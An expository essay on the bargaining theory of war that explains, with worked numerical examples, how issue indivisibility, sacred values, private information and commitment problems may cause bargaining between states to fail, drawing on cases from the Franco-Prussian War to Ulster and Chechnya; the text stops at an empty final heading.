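# Issue indivisibility and sacred stakes as causes of bargaining failure between states

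## Bargaining and the puzzle of war

The bargaining theory of war is a branch of political science that treats war as a failed negotiation. When two states want the same thing, such as a province or a say over who governs a neighbour, each can risk a war or accept a settlement. The theory asks why they sometimes fight when they could have settled. One proposed answer is that they cannot divide what they are fighting over, such as a throne that only one king can hold. A related answer is that one side refuses on principle to trade. Psychologists call something a person will not give up for any material benefit a sacred value. Scholars disagree about whether such obstacles cause wars in their own right, and their disagreement starts from a standard model of how states bargain.

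The model comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). Fearon began with the fact that wars recur despite the lives and money lost in them. Whatever terms end a war, both sides would have done better to agree on those terms at the outset and avoid the losses, even if the victor expected to gain more than it would lose by fighting. An explanation of war therefore has to show why two governments missed an agreement that both would have preferred, not just why war looked attractive to some leader. Fearon thought that several familiar explanations fail this test, including international anarchy, the absence of any authority above states. Anarchy explains why nobody stops a state from using force, but not why states would choose war over a less destructive way of settling a dispute.

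### A worked example

States A and B dispute a stake worth 1 to each of them. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.6 and the winner takes everything, but the war destroys 0.2 of the value, leaving the winner with 0.8. War is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to B. A will refuse any share below 0.48. B will refuse any share below 0.32, so it will not let A have more than 0.68. Both states therefore prefer any settlement that gives A between 0.48 and 0.68 to fighting.

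The bargaining range is the set of peaceful settlements that every party prefers to war. Bargaining fails when the parties fight even though such a settlement exists. In Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), A wins with probability p and war destroys a fraction d of the value, so the range runs from p(1 − d) to p(1 − d) + d. Its width is d, the amount the two sides save by not fighting.

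The settlement need not be fair. Suppose A holds only 0.3 of a disputed territory. A would rather fight than accept that share, since war is worth 0.48 to it. But B does better to give A another 0.18 and keep 0.52 than to fight for an expected 0.32. If both sides know all these values, B makes the concession and they avoid war.

Fearon expressed the costs of war slightly differently, measuring each side's costs relative to what it stands to gain. The same casualties then matter less to a state that cares more about winning, so a highly valued stake narrows the bargaining range. Some range remains as long as fighting has a cost.

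### What the model assumes

The example treats each state as a single actor, so it leaves out wars that occur because leaders collect the benefits while soldiers and taxpayers bear the costs. Fearon considered this cause of war very important in practice but set it aside. Powell modelled a version in which winning a war helps the ruling faction stay in office. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the faction in office keeps four fifths of whatever the state has and the other faction gets the rest. A's rulers have a 50 per cent chance of keeping office after a settlement and a 90 per cent chance after a victory. Even if B offers 0.68, the most it would concede, A's rulers expect 0.34 from peace and about 0.355 from war, so they fight even though A as a whole is worse off.

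The model also assumes that states are risk-neutral, meaning that they value a 50 per cent chance of the whole stake as much as half the stake for certain. Risk-averse states fit the model even better, because they will accept less to avoid the gamble of war, but risk-seeking states do not fit it. If both sides valued half the stake at only a quarter of the whole, A would hold out for a share of about 0.62 and B for about 0.51, which add up to more than the whole stake. Fearon doubted that many leaders have had such tastes, with Hitler as a possible exception.

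The model also assumes that the two sides agree on the odds. If they do not, they may see no settlement that both prefer to war. If a war would destroy a fifth of the value, and A puts its chance of winning at 0.6 while B puts its own at 0.7, A demands at least 0.48 and B at least 0.56, which together exceed the whole. This happens whenever the two estimates add up to more than 1.25. Fearon replied that there is only one true probability, and that two rational governments with the same information should arrive at the same estimate of it. If their estimates differ, either at least one government is reasoning badly, which his theory leaves out, or at least one knows something the other does not.

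Finally, the example assumes that A and B can divide the stake at any point between 0 and 1, which they cannot do if it is indivisible. Fearon also gave two explanations of war that keep this assumption, and any claim that indivisibility caused a war has to be weighed against both.

### Private information

Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and has reason to misstate. Suppose A can make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand but does not know how strong B is. A thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that B is weak, which would give A a 0.6 probability of winning a war, and a 30 per cent chance that B is strong, which would lower that probability to 0.4. A weak B would concede up to 0.68 and a strong B only 0.52. A is therefore sure to get 0.52 if it asks for that much. If it asks for 0.68, a weak B accepts but a strong B goes to war, which is worth 0.32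 to A. The higher demand yields an average of 0.7 × 0.68 + 0.3 × 0.32, or about 0.57, which is more than 0.52. So A makes the higher demand and runs a 30 per cent risk of a war that both sides would have avoided had A known B's strength.

A strong B cannot convince A of its strength just by announcing it, because A knows that a weak B would make the same announcement. To be believed, B has to take a step that a weak state would be reluctant to take, such as mobilizing troops, and such steps can themselves lead to war.

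Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. The Russians therefore made no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria in the talks of 1903, though nearly all historians of the case think Japan would have compromised. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved over the previous decade, but it could not use this knowledge in the talks. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

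The case is a good one, but Fearon himself questioned how far it generalizes. If hidden military strength were a common cause of war, leaders who met a stubborn opponent should conclude that they were less likely to win than they had thought. He knew of no clear instance of this in any crisis, though leaders often do revise their view of an opponent's willingness to fight.

Powell raised a different difficulty with models like the one above. In them, a fully informed state always prefers to make enough concessions to avoid war, as B did when it gave up 0.18, so learning more should make war less likely. But learning more brought war closer in 1939, when the British government, after Germany occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, became surer of what Hitler wanted and surer that it would not give it to him. Long civil wars are also hard to explain by a lack of information, since after some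 years of fighting each side knows the other well. Powell turned away from informational explanations in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, but he later described this as a research bet on limited evidence and did not claim to have proved that they fail.

### The commitment problem

A commitment problem exists when a settlement that both sides prefer to war fails because one side would later gain by breaking it and nobody can stop that side from doing so. This can happen even when neither side hides information or misjudges the situation.

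Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.6 this year, and both sides know it will rise to 0.9 next year and stay there. The stake yields its value every year, and both sides are patient, so a single year matters little compared with all the years that follow. If B fights now, it can expect 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 a year. If it waits, A will be able to expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from a war and will accept no less, which leaves B with at most 0.28, so B does better to fight now. Yet both would prefer a permanent division of 0.58 for A and 0.42 for B to war, and A would willingly promise it today. B has no reason to believe the promise, because next year A will be strong enough to demand more. Even if A gave up the entire stake this year, that would not make up for B's later losses.

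Powell gives the general condition. If the odds are about to shift by Δ against one side, and both sides are patient, the declining side fights when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

The condition holds when the shift in the odds, multiplied by the value that survives a war, exceeds the value that war destroys. With d = 0.2, the shift has to exceed 0.25, and the shift from 0.6 to 0.9 does. This test is hard to meet because it assumes that B, even after its decline, concedes only the minimum that keeps A from attacking. In Fearon's version, the rising state dictates terms and war imposes a fixed, one-time loss on each side, so almost any lasting shift is enough if the states are patient enough. Powell also showed that an advantage in striking first works in much the same way. With d still at 0.2, if a state's odds when it attacks are more than 0.25 better than its odds when the other side attacks, every division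 of the stake leaves at least one state better off attacking.

Germany's position in 1914 illustrates the logic. Its leaders watched Russian military power grow. In Fearon's account, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept more than it fears a future attack. A stronger Russia could press harder in the Balkans, and German and Austrian leaders thought that this might break up Austria-Hungary from within. Even if Russia had wished to promise restraint, the promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Fearon did not claim that this fear alone produced the war. The Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way over Serbia, but fear of the future made them more willing to risk that it would not.

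Powell thought the shift in the odds that the condition requires might look suspiciously large, since a state that sees its position weakening can usually spend more on arms and recover part of the loss.

The two mechanisms can also be hard to tell apart in a particular war. Smith (2024), in *Commitment problems and Russia's invasion of Ukraine*, attributes Russian and Ukrainian decisions before the 2022 invasion to an expected shift in power. İdrisoğlu and Spaniel (2024), in *Information problems and Russia's invasion of Ukraine*, attribute the invasion to what the Kremlin did not know about its own army's poor state and Ukraine's resolve. Both accounts may be right. But if specialists can explain one well-documented war by either mechanism, the failure of talks is not enough evidence for a third explanation, such as indivisibility.

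### Stakes that are sources of power

In the cases so far, power shifts for reasons outside the negotiation, such as faster economic growth, but sometimes the concession itself causes the shift. A state that gives up a mountain ridge also loses some of its ability to defend everything behind it. Fearon's example is the Winter War of 1939 between Finland and the Soviet Union. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they feared he would use the islands to extract more. On Fearon's account, the obstacle was Stalin's inability to commit himself to making no further demands, though to an outside observer the islands might have looked like an indivisible stake, one that a side would not yield on any terms.

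Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, showed that states need not fight over such objects. If each small piece of territory changes the odds of victory only a little, the state under pressure makes a series of small concessions and no war occurs. The final division depends on military technology. If extra territory adds little to a state's chances in a war, the two sides reach a stable division. If it adds a great deal, the weaker side eventually loses nearly everything, still without a war.

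War becomes possible when a small transfer of territory makes the odds of winning jump, as control of the far bank of a river might. Powell found that, for patient states, a jump of any size can lead to war if the side demanding the territory also dictates the terms, but the jump has to reach d/(1 − d), again 0.25 in the example, if the side under pressure dictates them. Fearon noted that war is also possible when territory can be divided only into large pieces. A patient state may then prefer war to giving up even the smallest piece, because the loss would weaken it in every later negotiation.

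### Fearon's third explanation

Suppose, then, that A and B cannot divide the stake. A's share must be 1 or 0, and both are outside the bargaining range of 0.48 to 0.68. Whichever state would get nothing prefers war, which is worth 0.48 to A and 0.32 to B. That state will fight, even though both know the odds and neither distrusts the other.

Fearon accepted this third explanation of war as logically sound but found it "less compelling" than private information and commitment problems. He thought that truly indivisible issues were rare in practice, since most disputes between states have many dimensions and a government that yields on one point can take money or a concession on another. He was not wholly convinced by his own example, the question of which prince should sit on the throne of Spain. He granted that leaders often behave as if a stake were indivisible, but he looked for the reason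 in domestic politics. Princes before the age of nationalism bought, sold and partitioned land, and later leaders found this much harder, in part because of how their publics would react. Powell went further and classed indivisibility as a commitment problem rather than a separate explanation.

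## Indivisible stakes as an explanation of war

A stake that can be divided only into large pieces need not cause a war. If A and B can halve the stake but cannot divide it any further, A can take 0.5, which lies within the bargaining range of 0.48 to 0.68, so neither state has reason to fight. A stake is indivisible when no available division falls within the bargaining range, whether for physical, legal, functional or moral reasons.

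By this definition, the same stake can be divisible in one dispute and indivisible in another. Suppose A's chance of winning rises to 0.8 while war still destroys a fifth of the value. Both sides now prefer a settlement to war only if A's share is between 0.64 and 0.84. A stake that can be split only into halves no longer allows such a settlement, but one that can be split into quarters does, because A could take 0.75.

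Whether indivisibility leads to war also depends on the costs of fighting. In the running example, a state that would get nothing always prefers to fight, because defeat cannot leave it worse off. In Fearon's version, a state bears its costs even when it loses. If B has a 10 per cent chance of winning and war would cost it 0.15, fighting is worth −0.05 to B, so it lets A have everything. Fearon thought that indivisibility could make war rational if the costs of fighting were low and the possible settlements happened to fall outside the bargaining range.

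### Four obstacles to division

The usual example of a physical obstacle to dividing a stake is a throne, since a kingdom has only one. The immediate issue behind the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 was which prince would take the throne of Spain. The candidate whom France opposed, a relative of the Prussian king, withdrew a week before France declared war. After the withdrawal, the French government demanded that the king promise never to support such a candidacy again, and he refused. By that point the two governments were quarrelling about a guarantee and prestige rather than the throne, which weakens the case as an example of indivisibility.

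Sovereignty is legally difficult to divide because ordinary doctrine allows a territory only one sovereign. Wars of secession are the hard case, since a region either becomes a state or does not. Yet one party can hold the legal title to a territory while another exercises the powers that go with it. In *Stall Wars*, Spaniel, Bils and Judd (2020) describe how the Tamil Tigers, who began fighting for a separate state in Sri Lanka in 1983, ran their own territory for more than two decades. They had a capital at Kilinochchi, working courts and a bank. Throughout that period, the two sides lived with a division of powers that neither would accept as a settlement.

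A functional obstacle exists when the parts are worth much less than the whole. The classic illustration is King Solomon's offer to cut a disputed baby in two, which would be physically easy but would leave both women with nothing. A stake is functionally indivisible when splitting it would waste more of its value than a war would destroy. In the running example, the two states expect a combined 0.8 from war, so a split can satisfy both as long as the parts together keep at least 0.8 of the original value.

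The Golan Heights, which Israel took from Syria in 1967 and Powell cites as a stake that is itself a source of military power, are a hard example of this kind. Half of a commanding height may be of little use to a defender. But the height matters so much only because each side fears what the other would do with it. If Israel and Syria could trust each other not to put guns there, they would be disputing only farmland and water, which they could divide. The functional obstacle is therefore the commitment problem that arises over strategic territory, and indivisibility adds little to the explanation.

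That leaves moral obstacles, where one side regards the act of dividing as a desecration. Here trust and clever drafting seem to help least.

### Sacred space and sacred land

Ron Hassner (2003), in *To Halve and to Hold*, argued that holy places, unlike other land, are indivisible because of how believers experience the sacred. *War on Sacred Grounds* (2009) showed that believers see any attempt to divide such a site or change its status as sacrilege. On Hassner's account, a holy place also has clear boundaries, so the parties cannot settle by redrawing them. Its sanctity is permanent, and believers cannot easily accept another site in its place. Hassner did find historical cases of substitution. Rome replaced Jerusalem for Christians when the Muslim conquest made pilgrimage unsafe, and a ruler whose rival controlled Mecca built the Dome of the Rock as an alternative. But founding a new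 centre requires a charismatic leader who knows religious law well, and few disputes produce such a leader.

Hassner reviewed the practical remedies that governments have tried, mostly in India and Israel, and classed them all as failures. Governments barred one group from the site, closed it for prayer, gave each group its own hours or put up barriers between them. In a 2010 essay, *The Pessimist's Guide to Religious Cooperation*, he allowed exceptions only for small folk shrines and concluded that coexistence is possible "where it matters the least".

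These cases are good evidence that believers will fight over a site that others could easily divide, but they are weaker evidence about war between states. The destruction of the mosque at Ayodhya in 1992 and the clashes over the Temple Mount in 2000 set communities against each other in places that one government already controlled. The cases Hassner counts as successes also show that religious rules can be flexible. Islamic law forbade fighting in the great sanctuary at Mecca, but when rebels seized it in 1979, the senior Saudi clergy found legal grounds for letting troops use firearms there.

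The anthropologist Richard Sosis raised a different objection in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*. He accepted that sacred objects and sacred spaces, such as temples and cemeteries, are generally indivisible, but he objected that Hassner and others had lumped them together with sacred land, such as a holy city or a promised country. People mark out a sacred space with walls and gates, control who enters and keep everyday activity away from it. This is impractical in a whole country, where residents have rubbish dumps and sewers and strangers pass through to trade. Sosis argued that believers cope by holding two ideas of the land, an ideal land that must remain whole and the physical land in which people live. Negotiators could divide the physical land if they left the ideal one alone.

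Sosis drew mainly on fieldwork in Israel. Religious Jews in the town of Tzfat told him that the holy people buried there and in neighbouring Meron protected both places from terrorism. In August 2002 a suicide bomber killed nine people on a bus at the Meron junction. When Sosis went back to the people he had interviewed, they kept their belief by moving the boundary, replying that the junction lay outside Meron's historical borders. He also observed that Jews who say "next year in Jerusalem" never say "West Jerusalem", even though few of them go to the eastern half and the two halves already hold separate elections.

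Sosis argues persuasively that the edges of holy land are vague, which gives negotiators some room to compromise. But his interviewees were adjusting to an event that nobody had asked them to approve, and asking them in advance to sign away part of the land is harder. His best evidence on that point is Gaza. By his account, Israeli governments had proclaimed it eternally united with Israel since 1972, yet they handed its administration to the Palestine Liberation Organization in 1993 and removed the Israeli settlements in 2005. Even this may show only that official proclamations overstated how sacred Gaza was. Sosis also noted that his examples came largely from one religion and one country. If he is right, the dispute over Jerusalem becomes smaller but remains, because the Temple Mount is a sacred space by his own definition.

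### Payments, linkage, turns and lotteries

States may still be able to reach a deal over a stake they cannot split, because the side that gives it up can receive something else. Fearon listed several ways to arrange such a deal.

The simplest way around indivisibility is a side payment in money. In the running example, A can take the whole stake and pay B between 0.32 and 0.52, or B can take it and pay A between 0.48 and 0.68. Either way, each state gets at least what it could expect from war, which is 0.48 for A and 0.32 for B. Side payments therefore restore the whole bargaining range, which is why *Issue Indivisibility*, a short teaching page from Game Theory 101, treats indivisibility as an explanation of war in theory but not in practice.

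If A makes a single payment of 0.4 at the start, however, B can keep it and still attack, for an expected 0.32 more. Instalments avoid this problem. Suppose the stake yields its value every year and A pays B 0.4 a year for as long as peace lasts. If B attacks, it gives up 0.4 a year for an expected 0.32 a year. If A stops paying, B attacks, and A's income falls from 0.6 a year to an expected 0.48. As long as both sides are patient and the odds do not change, they can keep this bargain without anyone to enforce it.

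States have bought off disputes in this way. Fearon cites the American purchases of Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and adds that threats of force in the United States Senate apparently made Napoleon keener to sell Louisiana. The price therefore reflected the odds of war, much as it does in the model. In 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it, but the two countries went to war anyway. The Cuban case shows why the textbook verdict is too quick, since one side may still refuse a payment that could, on paper, have satisfied both.

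A state can offer a concession on another issue instead of money, and it may give up less by doing so. A fishing ground near B's coast, for example, may be worth 0.4 to B but only 0.1 to A. Fearon cites James Morrow's proposal that private information explains why states often fail to link issues in this way.

The two sides can also take turns. If A holds the stake for seven months in every twelve, its share is about 0.58. Fearon doubted that anyone had suggested this for the Spanish throne, with three years for one dynasty and one for the other, because alternating kings would have violated too many conventions to work domestically. France and Spain do take turns administering Pheasant Island, an uninhabited islet in the river between them, but control of it matters little to either country. When the stake is valuable, taking turns works only if the side holding it is willing to give it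 up on time.

Finally, the parties can draw lots. Fearon's example is the Sicilian Mafia, whose bosses apparently avoided costly internal wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. This suggests that lotteries can work without a court to enforce them. But construction contracts come up repeatedly, so a family that loses one draw can hope to win the next, and a family that cheats can expect exclusion from later ones. These incentives are weaker for a throne or a capital city, which may come up for allocation only once in several generations.

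### Powell's objection

Powell argues that indivisibility is a commitment problem. His argument starts from the lottery and has five steps, illustrated here with the numbers from the running example.

1. If A and B fight over a stake that neither can share, one of them ends up with all of it. War is therefore a way of allocating the stake, which gives it to A with probability 0.6 and to B with probability 0.4 and destroys a fifth of its value.
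2. The two states could agree instead to draw lots at the same odds. A draw destroys nothing, so it is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B.
3. War is worth only 0.48 to A and 0.32 to B, so both prefer the draw.
4. An indivisible stake therefore still leaves at least one settlement that both sides prefer to war, and the lack of such a settlement cannot be what makes them fight.
5. The obstacle is that the loser of the draw can refuse to accept the result. If A wins, B has nothing, and by attacking it can expect 0.32. Both states can see this coming, so the draw settles nothing.

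Powell compared the draw to binding arbitration in a contract dispute. Both parties save legal fees if the arbitrator gives them roughly the chances they would have had in court, but the saving disappears if the loser can sue anyway. He stated the argument for any costly way of settling a dispute, as long as the two sides agree on the odds. The argument also covers risk-seeking states, because a draw with the same odds as war offers them the gamble without the destruction.

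The arithmetic is correct, but it is less clear that it rules out indivisibility as an explanation of war. In Powell's model, war eliminates the defeated state, so nobody remains to contest the result. A draw leaves both armies intact, so if B loses the draw, it still has a 0.4 chance of winning a war. War has the same odds as the draw but also enforces its result, and that enforcement is part of what the two sides get by fighting.

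A divisible stake needs no enforcer. If A holds 0.58 and B holds 0.42, each has more than it could expect from attacking, and the division holds as long as the odds don't change. The commitment problem in Powell's fifth step therefore goes away if the stake is made divisible or if an enforcer is supplied. One can infer from the model, though Powell did not write this, that indivisibility and the lack of an enforcer cause the war together, and that calling it a commitment problem names only one of the two causes.

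Powell relabelled indivisibility as a commitment problem, but he also warned that the term would become a catch-all if the inability to commit led to war in a different way in every case. He set out to show that a large, rapid shift in power led to war in several of them. In the lottery, the balance of power is the same before and after the draw, so the shift, Δ, is zero and his condition for war, Δ(1 − d) > d, does not hold. Even if indivisibility is a commitment problem, it works differently from the others he described.

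### A similar failure with a divisible stake

Spaniel and colleagues later built on Powell's reading in formal work. They agree that a weighted coin flip could resolve a dispute over an indivisible stake, but that the states could not credibly promise to abide by the result. They then describe a war in which the two sides can divide the stake at any point but fail to settle for a closely related reason.

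In their model a war takes time, and each side holds part of the stake while it lasts. Suppose A is strong and patient. It has a 0.9 chance of winning in the end but would hold only 0.2 of the stake during the fighting. B is weak and impatient and would hold the other 0.8. War costs each side 0.1 a year. A gives the years after the war nine tenths of the weight in its calculations, while B gives them only three tenths. War is then worth

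0.1 × (0.2 − 0.1) + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 to A, and

0.7 × (0.8 − 0.1) + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.52 to B.

The two figures add up to 1.34, so no permanent division can satisfy both.

In a better deal, B would keep 0.8 for as long as the war would have lasted and then fall back to 0.1, which would be worth 0.59 to B and 0.83 to A. But B would fight rather than hand over the difference when the time came, and A knows this from the start. Power never shifts in this model, and the authors describe the result as a distinct kind of commitment problem closely connected to indivisibility. The mechanism works only if the two sides differ in patience and the war is of middling length, since a war that ended at once or never ended would leave room for a deal.

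Their leading example is Sri Lanka. The Tigers eventually lost, but for more than twenty years they had much of what they wanted. Both sides could have refused to share sovereignty over the same land because the Tigers cared a great deal about the next ten years and the government could wait, though an observer might reasonably have blamed indivisibility.

### Three failures at once

Powell's draw breaks down because the loser is left with nothing, but compensation would change that. Suppose A and B agree that the winner will pay the loser in yearly instalments, 0.4 if A wins and 0.56 if B wins. If B loses, it gets 0.4, more than the 0.32 it could expect from war. If A loses, it gets 0.56, more than the 0.48 it could expect from war. The winner keeps 0.6 if it is A or 0.44 if it is B, which is also better than fighting, so nobody has to enforce the result. Before the draw, A can expect about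 0.58 and B about 0.42.

States that can pay each other in this way hardly need the draw, however, since A could simply take the stake and pay B. The draw becomes essential only when payment is impossible, and then it needs an enforcer. In the model, therefore, a war over an indivisible stake requires three failures at once:

- the sides can find no division that both accept, including a division of time;
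- they can find no payment that both accept, in money or on another issue;
- nobody can enforce a draw.

This conclusion comes from the model and assumes that the two sides agree on the odds and expect them to stay the same. It sets a demanding test, with three requirements, for anyone who blames a particular war on indivisibility. Proving that Spain could have only one king meets only the first.

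The test also assumes that each side cares only about who ends up with the stake and how much the fighting destroys. That may be wrong for the disputes in which indivisibility looks most plausible. If a government in B's position wants only the best available chance of holding a shrine, it will accept an enforceable draw, because 0.4 is better than 0.32. A government that believes it may never consent to the shrine's loss will refuse, since agreeing to the draw means agreeing in advance that the enemy may have the shrine. It can fight at exactly the same odds with a clear conscience, because if it loses the war, the enemy will have taken the shrine without its consent.

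This too is an extension of the model. The draw is worth only 0.08 more to B than war, and only 0.12 more to A. If B regards its own consent as a wrong, and this lowers the draw's value to it by 0.1, the draw is worth 0.3 to B. War is worth 0.32, so B would rather fight. If war destroyed four fifths of the value, the draw would be worth 0.32 more to B than war, and only a government that attached great weight to its consent would still refuse. A government that will not consent under any circumstances would refuse the draw however destructive the war.

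Powell's third step fails against an opponent like this. The draw is no longer better than war for both sides, and an enforcer would not help, because the government objects to entering the agreement, not to the risk that the other side will break it. Fearon allowed one exception to the rule that war is wasteful: a state that enjoys fighting for its own sake. A government that cannot consent does not enjoy fighting, but it shares that state's unusual preference for reaching an outcome by war rather than peacefully. In this case, indivisibility explains war separately from the commitment problem, but the explanation lies in what the government believes it may agree to and has little to do with the physical or legal nature of the stake. Sosis gives some reason to expect such governments to be rare, since he found that most people who profess extreme commitments to sacred land do not act on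 them.

### When sharing costs more than fighting

A stake can also appear indivisible because it is expensive to guard. Most bargaining models include the cost of fighting but leave out the cost of the armies that keep the peace. Powell included both, and assumed that each state must spend something every year to deter the other and that a state which wins a war can stop spending. If both states are patient, at least one of them will attack when their combined burden of deterrence exceeds the fraction of value that war would destroy. Any advantage in arming for an attack makes an attack more likely.

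In the running example, suppose that A and B share the stake and each spends 0.12 a year on guarding its part. A now needs a share of at least 0.6 to match its war payoff of 0.48. B needs at least 0.44 to match its war payoff of 0.32, so it will let A have no more than 0.56. There is no bargaining range, even though the two states could divide the stake in any proportion. A side payment cannot restore the range, because the states' combined payoff is only 0.76 in peace, compared with 0.8 in war.

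Powell found this reasoning in a letter President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. Eisenhower thought the United States could deter a Soviet attack, but he feared that if the expense went on indefinitely, it "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". He wondered whether the country's duty to future generations might require it to start the war at a time of its choosing. The United States instead went on paying for deterrence for more than three decades, so the letter shows only that a leader considered the argument.

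Obstacles based on cost call for a different remedy than moral ones. If two states cannot share a border region because garrisons on both sides cost too much, inspectors or a demilitarized zone could reduce the expense and restore a range of divisions that both would accept. Neither measure would satisfy a government that regards the boundary line itself as a desecration.

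## How political claims make a stake indivisible

A government may treat a boundary line as a desecration even though its predecessors bargained over the same line. Since the land has not changed, the explanation must lie in what people claim about it. The political scientist Stacie Goddard argued in *Uncommon Ground* (2006) and *Constructing Indivisibility* (2009) that leaders make territory indivisible through the way they justify their claims to it. She thought rational choice theorists had avoided explaining indivisibility by reducing it to some other feature of bargaining, as Powell does when he treats it as a commitment problem. She also rejected the view that ethnic or religious attachment determines whether territory is indivisible, since politicians can use the same identity in different ways.

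### Justifications that bind their users

In Goddard's theory, a leader who claims territory needs allies and picks a justification that will win them over. That justification may alienate others, and the leader cannot easily drop it once a coalition has formed around it. The two coalitions can still bargain if their justifications allow for the other side's claim. Otherwise, a leader can recognize the opponent's claim only by contradicting the reason the allies joined. When both leaders are in this position, their claims are incompatible and the territory appears indivisible, though neither leader may have intended that.

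Goddard applied the theory to Ulster, the northern province of Ireland where Protestants were concentrated, and argued that it did not have to become indivisible. In 1885 British politicians were still willing to bargain over Irish self-rule. The Conservative viceroy, Lord Carnarvon, secretly discussed it with the nationalist leader Charles Stewart Parnell, who later advised Irish voters in Britain to support the Conservatives. In 1886 the Liberal prime minister, William Gladstone, introduced a Home Rule bill that would have divided powers, giving domestic affairs to a parliament in Dublin and leaving foreign policy, defence and trade to London.

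Lord Randolph Churchill, a leading Conservative, then played "the Orange card", an appeal to the Protestants of the Orange Order. He declared that Ulster would fight and that Ulster would be right, a slogan from which Goddard took the title of her chapter on the episode, *Ulster Will Fight* (2010). The appeal helped to defeat Gladstone, but it also limited what later Conservatives could accept. By 1912 their leader, Andrew Bonar Law, was promising to support Ulster in whatever resistance it chose, and almost half a million people signed pledges against Home Rule. The nationalists had also limited what they could accept by claiming self-rule as the right of a single Irish nation, which left them no principle for treating the Protestant north separately. Their leader, John Redmond, called the idea of two nations in Ireland a blasphemy.

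The secret talks of 1885 are good evidence for Goddard, because a Conservative minister was exploring a bargain that his party later made it a duty to resist. But Ulster's Protestants had reasons to fear a Dublin parliament whatever Churchill said. They were a minority in Ireland as a whole, and their industries depended on British markets. They also had their own ideas about democratic legitimacy and sovereignty, which Reid examines in *Democracy, Sovereignty and Unionist Political Thought during the Revolutionary Period in Ireland*. By July 1914 the two sides were arguing mainly over which side of a Home Rule boundary two mixed counties, Tyrone and Fermanagh, should fall on. They failed to agree, but Britain partitioned the island a few years later.

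### Disputes that harden with age

In Goddard's account, leaders lock themselves into their claims while competing for support. Hassner, whose work on holy places treats indivisibility as a feature of belief, described a slower process in *The Path to Intractability*, where he argued that territorial disputes become harder to settle as they age. The state that holds the land builds roads and settlements that connect the land to the rest of the country, and symbolic claims gradually replace material ones. People come to see the territory as an irreplaceable whole with fixed boundaries, much as believers see a shrine.

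Israeli claims to the West Bank changed in this way after Israel captured it in 1967. That summer the Israeli minister Yigal Allon proposed keeping the Jordan Valley for its military value and leaving most of the populated hill country under Arab rule. Ten years later Menachem Begin came to power believing that the whole area belonged to the Jewish people by right.

Old disputes would be harder to settle on average even if no dispute became harder over time, because the easy ones end first. Suppose that half of all new disputes are easy, with a 10 per cent chance of settlement each year, and half are hard, with a 1 per cent chance. In the first year the parties settle 5.5 per cent of them. After twenty years most of the easy disputes have been settled, and the yearly rate among those that remain is about 2.2 per cent. A falling settlement rate is therefore weak evidence for Hassner's claim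 that disputes harden over time. Changes within a single dispute, as in the West Bank, are better evidence, though a change of government partly caused the change there.

### Long time horizons and the wars in Chechnya

The political scientist Monica Duffy Toft argued in 2006 that indivisible issues and very long time horizons account for a significant share of the violence since the Cold War ended. She linked both to nationalism and religious belief. A nationalist may see the present generation as holding the homeland in trust for its descendants, and a believer may expect rewards that outlast death. Either view makes the costs of war seem small compared with what is at stake.

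In Fearon's version of the bargaining model, war imposes a fixed, one-time loss, so a long horizon can make a stake indivisible. Suppose A has a 0.6 chance of winning and war would cost each side as much as two years' enjoyment of the whole stake. If both governments look ten years ahead, the cost is a fifth of the stake's value, and they can settle on any share for A between 0.4 and 0.8, including half. If they look two hundred years ahead, the cost is a hundredth of the value, and the range narrows to between 0.59 and 0.61. Half is now outside the range, so a stake that they can divide only into halves has become indivisible. A finer division would still prevent war, so a long horizon is dangerous mainly when the stake is also hard to divide.

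Toft studied Russia's two wars in Chechnya, a mostly Muslim republic in the Caucasus that declared independence in 1991. Stalin had deported the entire Chechen population in 1944, which gave Chechens a strong reason to want their own state there. Russia invaded in 1994, and the war had reached a stalemate by 1996, when the two sides agreed to postpone deciding Chechnya's status until the end of 2001. The second war began in 1999, after Islamist commanders based in Chechnya led fighters into neighbouring Dagestan.

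The 1996 agreement complicates the case. Both sides tolerated an undecided status for three years, and the truce failed partly because Chechnya's government could not control its own commanders, which looks more like a commitment problem. Attachment to a homeland also does not explain why Moscow refused to give up a small, poor republic. Many Russian leaders feared that other republics would secede too.

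### Refusing one claimant to deter the others

Barbara Walter developed this fear into a general explanation. A government that faces several potential separatists may fight the first to discourage the rest, even if granting the first group's demands would do it little harm. In her statistical work on self-determination movements, governments were less likely to make concessions when the country had more ethnic groups and when the land that might later be disputed was more valuable.

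In the running example, this can remove the bargaining range. Suppose A is the government and B a separatist region, with the usual range of 0.48 to 0.68 for A's share. There are three other regions of the same value, and each will demand 0.32 if A makes a deal with B. If fighting B has a one-in-four chance of deterring each of them, it saves A an expected 0.08 per region, or 0.24 in all. That raises the value of fighting for A from 0.48 to 0.72, which is more than the 0.68 B will concede. With only two other regions, fighting would be worth 0.64, and A and B could still settle.

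A stake that a government defends to deter claims by other regions is still divisible, and the government would divide it if those regions could not see the deal. This deterrence argument also depends on private information, since a show of resolve deters only claimants who are unsure how determined the government is.

Russia's record partly supports Walter. In February 1994, months before it invaded Chechnya, Moscow signed a power-sharing treaty with Tatarstan, another restive republic. By 1998 it had signed such treaties with more than forty regions, so concessions did spread. But the Tatarstan treaty also shows that fear of precedent did not stop Moscow from sharing power, though it still refused to let any republic leave.

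### Experiments on public belief

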